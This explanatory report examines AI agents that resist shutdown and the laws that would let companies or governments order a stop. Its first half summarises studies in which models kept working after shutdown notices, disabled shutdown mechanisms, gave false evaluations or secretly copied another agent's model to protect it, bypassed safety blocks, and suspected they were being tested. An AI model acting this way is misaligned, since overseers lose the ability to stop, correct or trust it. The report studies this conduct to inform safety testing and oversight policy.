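The supplier's log would look much the same in all four cases. Neither a clearer message nor a better connection would fix them all, because the message may never have arrived, or the subagent may have read it and carried on. The toolkits Khan tested let actions take effect after a cancellation with no AI model involved, so continued activity alone is not evidence that a model resisted. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, make a similar point about harmful behaviour in general. A model that fails to recognise a problem needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and goes ahead.

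### Palisade Research's tests in 2025

The best-known shutdown tests come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, the model received a notice that running the command again would shut it down. Palisade counted a trial as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

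The team ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown mattered more. When the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

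### Whether the instructions were ambiguous

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models were trying to finish the maths, not to survive. The company's researchers rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. Whenever the model had permission to be shut down but did not comply at once, its written reasoning mentioned completing the task or saving its progress. The user had asked for both the maths and the shutdown without saying which came first.

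The table shows how often each model failed to comply. The columns are not directly comparable, because Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure.

| What the user's message said | Grok 4 in Palisade's tests | Gemini 2.5 Pro in Google DeepMind's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 88% to 95% | 93% |
| Allow shutdown | 72% | 16% |
| Allow it even if it interrupts the task | 67% | – |
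| Shutdown comes before every other instruction | 2% | 0% |

Gemini's rate of resistance to shutdown stayed at 0% even when the message added that a newer model would replace it, which should have triggered any drive to survive. The same instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, in over 500 runs. When the shutdown order came after the maths was finished, all three models complied every time.

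Palisade replied that ambiguous instructions can't be the whole explanation, because some models still resisted shutdown after the team clarified them. Turner's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives higher figures for Grok 4, 93% to 97%. These apparently come from tests that put the shutdown instruction in the system prompt, which holds a deployer's standing instructions, instead of in the user's message. If so, the result is a concern for companies, because the system prompt is where they would naturally put a rule about shutdown.

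Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified wording and found it less effective than its own, so two instructions that look clear to a person can have different effects. One commenter on the post objected that "ambiguity" is the wrong word. The commenter thinks the models recognise that a shutdown would prevent them from finishing, and act on that unless an instruction is forceful enough to override it. The commenter expects this tendency to grow as developers train models on longer tasks, and doubts that anyone can write a rule for every such conflict. One of the researchers answered that the problem is much less worrying if a plain sentence giving shutdown priority keeps working.

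Ambiguity explains the results for Gemini, o3 and GPT-5 well, but it explains Grok 4's less well, because Grok 4 resisted in 67% of trials even though the instruction addressed exactly the conflict it faced. None of these results is good evidence that a model wants to survive. For the bicycle maker, why a subagent resists shutdown matters less than when it stops, because one that buys 50,000 levers first has already done the damage.

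Thorstad adds that Palisade used a single task with no significant harm at stake, and that one model accounted for most of the resistance that remained after Palisade clarified the instructions. These are strong objections to using the tests as evidence that future AI would resist shutdown during a catastrophe, which is Thorstad's subject. They matter less to a company, because most of its stop orders will interrupt ordinary work.

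Even low rates of non-compliance matter when there are many agents. If 2% of 500 agents ignore a stop message, ten keep working. A test with no failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which would leave one or two of the 500 running. Agents that share a model and instructions may also fail together, so the number could sometimes be far higher. Palisade Research reported in February 2026 that a robot controlled by a language model had also resisted shutdown. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it.

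### Agents that protect other agents

In Palisade's tests, the model's task gave it a reason to keep running. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would also keep another model running when nobody had asked them to and doing so conflicted with their task.

An agent at a fictional company had to grade a second agent's work or manage the server that stored its model. Doing the job properly would lead to the second agent being shut down or deleted. The first agent learned from company files or memory notes how well the two had worked together, summarised as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Across six scenarios, the researchers counted how often the first agent gave false evaluations, interfered with the shutdown or copied the second agent's model without authorisation. They also checked whether agents behaved differently when told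 that nobody was monitoring them.

All eight models protected the other agent from shutdown in some scenarios, even when the trust score was low. They did so more often for trusted partners, at rates of up to 99%. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task openly, while the other models tended to act covertly. An open refusal also leaves the other agent running, but staff know that the shutdown has not happened.

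Models also responded differently to their own shutdown when another agent was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of another agent, compared with 1% when it did not. A company that tests each agent alone could therefore underestimate how often they would resist shutdown in a team.

In early March, shortly before these results came out, Google DeepMind published research that raises a possible objection to them. According to Kahn, it found that earlier cases of models scheming against their own shutdown depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of the goal. Without such language, which business prompts almost never contain, the risk fell to almost nothing. Dawn Song, who led the peer-protection research, replied that her team's prompts did not stress the goal.

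That reply is only partly convincing. The standard prompt ended with general advice to keep working until there was nothing left to do, and it told the agent that it did not need permission to complete its task. The advice appears in the supplement to the team's follow-up study, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, which added several controls:

- a version without this advice;
- explicit instructions to comply with the company's policy or the user's request;
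- a customer database in place of the second agent's model, to check whether agents simply avoid losing valuable files;
- a choice between protecting the second agent and protecting a trusted human partner;
- software that companies already use to run agents, in which, Kahn reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently made unauthorised copies.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication from later in 2026, repeated the original experiments on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they re-ran Gemini 3 Flash using their original set-up. The highest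 published rates therefore do not reliably predict how the same product will behave a few months later.

The replication also replaced the second agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested protected the person about as often as the AI. This counts against the idea that models are loyal to other AIs in particular. The result fits one explanation that Potter and colleagues considered, which is that safety training has given models too broad an idea of harm. But they also considered role-play, patterns in the training data and a real motive to preserve others.

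Misreading seems an unlikely explanation, at least for Kimi K2.5. In 99% of the runs where it protected the other agent, its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification. But that figure relies on another AI model's classification of the reasoning, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision. A commenter on the replication found the results very hard to interpret without seeing the transcripts.

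Whatever the cause, the bicycle maker can avoid much of the problem by not letting one agent decide whether another keeps running. An ordinary program could compare the negotiator's error rate with a fixed limit, and a person could check a sample of the work that rate is based on.

### What is known about newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are no longer their developers' newest, and direct shutdown tests of the newest models seem scarce. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no test in which somebody orders the model to shut down, and the closest tests concern narrower limits.

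| Situation | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has blocked an action as unsafe | Retrying the action or bypassing the block | 5% | 0% |
| An access error or policy warning blocks the task | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
| A message board urges the agent to act improperly | Following the instructions | 52% | 0% |

Astra does much better than its predecessor, and explicit wording helped it too. The card also reports simulations by the UK AI Security Institute. In these, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

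These results are encouraging but can't replace a shutdown test, because a model can accept a blocked action and still finish its task another way, but it must give up the task to accept a shutdown. The 19% also shows that Astra sometimes keeps going when a barrier prevents it from finishing a task.

### Models that suspect a test

Newer models often write that they suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found this in 41.1% of Astra's runs, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort. The rate rose to 50.6% at Astra's highest effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. Checking only what a model writes may also miss some suspicion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 notes that models do not always put their awareness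 of a test into words.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested could make it look more or less compliant. It may obey an order it would otherwise disregard, or it may treat the order as a puzzle to solve. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply. The share was 89% among failures where the user had told it in advance to allow shutdown. The researchers compare this to an escape room player who is told that taking a key will end the game and assumes the warning is part of the game.

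Researchers have so far found it hard to measure the effect of suspicion. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly overrode its operators' decision in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion, and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. That is too few runs to show whether suspicion made a difference. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that produce failures, so their rates do not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

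Resistance to shutdown still matters when a model treated the situation as artificial, because an agent could mistake a genuine stop order for an artificial one. Anthropic's models made the same error about their targets, explaining away evidence that they were real, and then reached real organisations' systems.

### From a test to a working network

In these experiments a single running agent faces the shutdown, and the "peer" exists only in files and memory notes. In the lever purchase, the manager's shutdown order might reach the negotiating subagent through the orchestrator. The manager could write in the orchestrator's instructions that shutdown takes priority, but the orchestrator might leave this out when it instructs the subagent. The experiments also don't show whether resistance spreads between agents, as cheating did in Vaid's teams. OpenAI's test agents helped one another in July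 even though this set back their own tasks, but that is not evidence that they would have protected one another from shutdown.

The experiments are good evidence that models from several developers can keep working after an order to stop, and that wording and the presence of another agent can change how often they do. They don't give the bicycle maker a rate it could use for its own system. Unannounced drills during routine work would give a better estimate, because the agents would have less reason to suspect a test. The company should send the stop message first and cancel the logins a little later, since doing both at once would hide any agent that ignored the message.

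## Who may order a shutdown

If a company cannot or will not stop its agents, someone else may have to make it stop them. Existing laws and current proposals involve three different powers, though news reports often call all of them a "kill switch".

| Power | Who holds it | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping its own system | The company that runs it | The software vendor halts every copy of the purchasing agent |
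| Withdrawing a product | A regulator | An authority bars the vendor from selling the agent until it repairs a fault |
| Ordering an emergency stop | A government | An official orders the model company to cut off the model tonight |

An emergency order achieves little if the company has never built a way to carry it out. A company with a working stop function may also choose not to use it. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a suspicious run did not need to stop.

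### Stopping and withdrawing systems under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This duty starts on the same dates as the other high-risk requirements. It will not cover an agent that only orders brake levers.

If the Commission treats linked agents as one high-risk system, as its draft guidelines suggest, the stop function would have to cover all of them. Halting the agent that ranks job applicants would not be enough if another agent kept writing to them.

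Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority can investigate an AI system that may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Withdrawal prevents further supply, while a recall can also mean disabling copies that customers already have. The company gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority decides, unless the danger is too urgent. If the company does not act on the order, the authority can provisionally ban the system from its national market.

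The Commission has a similar power over general-purpose models. It can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that does not comply.

These procedures suit a faulty product better than a group of agents in the middle of an attack. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face within three days. An authority can move faster in urgent cases, but it first has to learn that the system exists and who is responsible for it.

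### California's path back to the kill switch

California's legislature approved a shutdown duty in August 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant ending:

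- the training of the model;
- the operation of the model, where the developer controlled it;
- the operation of every derivative that the developer controlled.

Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, so the definition covered agents running on the developer's own machines. It would also have covered the little-used copy that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July.

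SB 1047 left the shutdown decision to the developer. The developer had to describe in advance when it would carry out a full shutdown and consider whether stopping the model could disrupt critical infrastructure. The state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke the law, but no official had emergency power to order a shutdown.

Jackson (2025) reports in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face all criticised the bill, and that opponents called some of its requirements technically infeasible. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings. A group of experts he had convened published a report in June 2025, and Jackson notes that it did not mention a kill switch. SB 53, the law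 that followed, does not require developers to be able to shut down their models.

Newsom returned to the idea after the summer's attacks by AI agents. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes his order of 18 September as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) did not itself create a kill switch. It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, and to address whether they were technically feasible and likely to work. The agency had to consider at least four:

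- placing independent verification organisations inside the largest developers' labs;
- having such organisations check the safety documents that developers must file;
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with continuing independent checks that it works;
- adding loss-of-control incidents to those that developers must report.

Five days later the governor named four advisers: the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

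### What the California report recommends

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Its recommendations give state officials no new power unless the legislature turns them into law. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report proposes requiring companies to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and allowing the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

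The report therefore goes further than SB 1047 by proposing a government power to order shutdowns alongside the company's duty. It also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Unlike a shutdown order, a cap would restrict development before an emergency.

*Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that state officials could order a shutdown when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. That condition makes the order a last resort. An order would probably have made little difference in July, because OpenAI was trying to stop its agents but did not know everything it had to switch off. A tested shutdown protocol would have been more useful.

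A law based on the report would also have to define an emergency. If officials had to wait for proof of serious harm, the order would often come too late. A lower threshold, such as credible evidence that a company has lost control of its agents, would allow earlier action but cause more false alarms. The alert of 27 June, for example, was consistent with both a breakout and a normal hacking test.

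Testing is the most promising part of the proposal, but it will take time to arrange. The executive order gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish criteria for organisations that want to become independent verifiers. Verifiers will have to check more than whether a model stops answering. For example, they could run drills that also look for subagents that are still running and forgotten copies of the model.

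Newsom has presented the recommendations as a blueprint for state legislation, but Congress could limit what California may do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. In a summary on 19 November, one of its sponsors instead promised to keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rules do, but the sponsors have not yet published bill text to match.

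### The federal AI Kill Switch Act

A separate federal bill sets out in more detail how an emergency order would work. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Those companies would have to maintain the ability to stop the system. An emergency order would then proceed as follows:

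1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The secretary orders a proportionate response, which can range from suspending particular accounts to shutting down the whole system.
3. The company preserves the model's weights and operating records, warns users as far as practicable and confirms that it has complied.
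4. The department checks this through an audit, an inspection or technical data, and the secretary reports to Congress.
5. The company can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

A company that disobeys an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

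Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. They also include interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down and hiding from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The broadest category is loss of control, where a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This category has no minimum level of harm, so it could cover trivial misbehaviour as well as a disaster.

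The bill may not cover the July attack. It applies only to incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only to systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) nevertheless presents the bill as a response to that attack. The government could argue that the test ended once the agents attacked a real company, since the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that its exercise was still running.

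In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

### What happened when the US government restricted Claude

The US government has already caused a widely used model to go offline without using a shutdown law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it concluded that it could not comply any other way. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown.

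According to Anthropic's account, summarised by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards on Fable 5's hacking abilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. On 30 June, the company announced that Commerce had lifted the controls and said it would begin restoring access the next day (post quoted in Willison, 2026). The models had been unavailable for more than two weeks.

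Lieu's office says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". Restricting users by nationality is a clumsy way to deal with a flaw in a model, and it also cut off Americans, whom the directive did not mention. In a statement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic itself supported letting the government block unsafe deployments under a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law.

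### Why the UK government rejected a kill switch

The UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes the reason that superintelligent systems created in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. This is a serious objection to halting AI development in Britain, because American labs would continue their work. It is less convincing against an emergency power over AI services used in Britain, because a British order could still require a company to cut off customers in the country or stop machines in a British data centre, wherever the model came from.

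Supporters of shutdown powers usually have in mind a system that is already doing harm. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which backs the AI Kill Switch Act, argues that governments must be able to shut down AI systems that threaten national security. His argument also applies to Britain, but a British government would depend on foreign companies or governments to shut down a model that runs abroad. That is a reason to negotiate agreements with them in advance, though a domestic power would still have some use.

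### Who decides, what stops and when

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches but have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters favoured requiring a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful AI, but those voters could still disagree about who should use it, on which systems and when.

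The company knows its own systems best and can usually stop them fastest, but it loses money and customers by doing so. An official has no revenue at stake but may know very little about what the agents are doing. It therefore makes sense to give the company the first duty to act and let an official intervene if it refuses, as California's report proposes. This works only if officials receive enough information to recognise a refusal, because a company that says it is "still investigating" might be careful or stalling.

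The scope of a shutdown matters as much as who orders it. If the bicycle maker's negotiating subagent starts sending fraudulent orders, an official could have the bicycle maker's account suspended, the model's access to purchasing tools disabled, or the whole model shut down. Suspending the account might be enough, while shutting down the model would also stop every other customer's agents. The AI Kill Switch Act lists several intermediate measures, including slowing the system's output and returning to an earlier version.

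The bill is less clear about when a shutdown may be ordered. The rules it requires could provide for measures against a "credible risk" of an incident, but the secretary can issue an emergency order only after an incident has occurred. That limit may not delay an order much, because a loss of control counts as an incident even if nobody has been harmed.

### Objections to an emergency power

An emergency order can seriously harm a company before it can respond. The usual argument for allowing this is that agents act too quickly for a hearing to come first, so the government should act and then justify itself. The AI Kill Switch Act follows this approach, but the company's first appeal goes to the same secretary who issued the order, and the bill sets no deadline for the court. A law could instead make every order expire after a few days unless a judge renewed it, just as agents' credentials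 can be set to expire unless renewed. The government would then have to keep showing that the order was still justified.

Officials could also misuse the power, for example to punish a company for criticising the government or to help its competitor. The consultation in the federal bill is only a modest protection, because all three officials serve the same president. Narrow triggers, published reasons and court review would help more. The loss-of-control category is open to misuse, since an official looking for a pretext could probably find some unintended behaviour in any large system. But rejecting a kill-switch law would not remove the danger, because a government without a specific power may use a broader one with fewer limits designed for shutdowns, as the June directive shows.

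Honest mistakes are probably more likely than political abuse. An official might misread an alert, or a company might obey a convincing fake order that a hacker sent in the official's name. Companies therefore need a secure way to verify an order, just as a supplier needs a way to check an agent's authority. Starting with the narrowest measure that could work would also limit the damage from a mistake.

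Finally, many services may depend on the model. If a hospital's agents arrange patient transfers, a sudden stop could do more harm than the fault that prompted it. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider such disruption during a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules. For an emergency order, it requires only that the action be proportionate to the incident, which is a weaker safeguard for the hospital.

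A backup model can reduce this dependence. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, so customers could switch to one of them. But agents may behave differently on another model, so a company that switches without having tested them on it could cause a new failure. Hospitals and similar services should test a fallback in advance, including a way for staff to take over without AI.

### Whom an order could reach

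Even a well-designed order has to be addressed to somebody who can carry it out.

| Case | Whom an order could reach | What might keep running |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's internal agents | The developer, which controls the models, machines and credentials | Copies and accounts that the developer has not found |
| Many firms' agents on one hosted model | The model company and, if the law allows, each agent's vendor or deployer | Ordinary scripts, actions already under way, and agents that switch models |
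| Agents on downloaded models in several countries | Deployers, data centres and online services in the country that issues the order | Agents on private computers or in other countries |

The company responsible for internal agents is relatively easy to identify, but a shutdown law may not cover them. SB 1047 would have covered them well because its definition of a shutdown included training and every copy under the developer's control, whether or not the developer had released the model. The AI Kill Switch Act might not apply. The EU AI Act excludes research and testing before a model or system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Even a law that covered internal agents would depend on somebody telling the government about them. In July, OpenAI itself learned of its agents' attack too late for an official to send it a useful order.

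A hosted model gives the government one powerful place to intervene. If an update made thousands of companies' purchasing agents confuse single items with boxes of ten, the model company could correct the fault for everyone by restoring the previous version. A full shutdown would be excessive because it would also stop agents helping to cancel the bad orders. If only the bicycle maker's agents were misbehaving, it would be better to order the suspension of the bicycle maker's account. The federal bill would not let the secretary give orders directly to the bicycle maker, because the company does not sell access to a model or earn $500 million from one. An EU authority could give it orders directly if the agents presented a risk covered by the Act.

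Agents that run on downloaded models in several countries are the hardest to shut down. If a group of them uses rented servers in the United States and Germany and a private computer in Brazil, the model's developer can't stop any of them. SB 1047 would not have required it to, because the bill's shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. An EU withdrawal order could make the developer stop offering the model in Europe, but it would not delete copies people already have.

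The American and German governments could each try to have the servers in their own country shut down, if their laws allowed it. SB 1047 would have placed some duties on data-centre operators, but only for customers renting enough computing power to train one of the largest models. Running a few agents takes far less. The agent in Brazil would keep running until the Brazilian authorities found its owner. Banks, shops and other online services in all three countries could refuse its requests without waiting for a government order.
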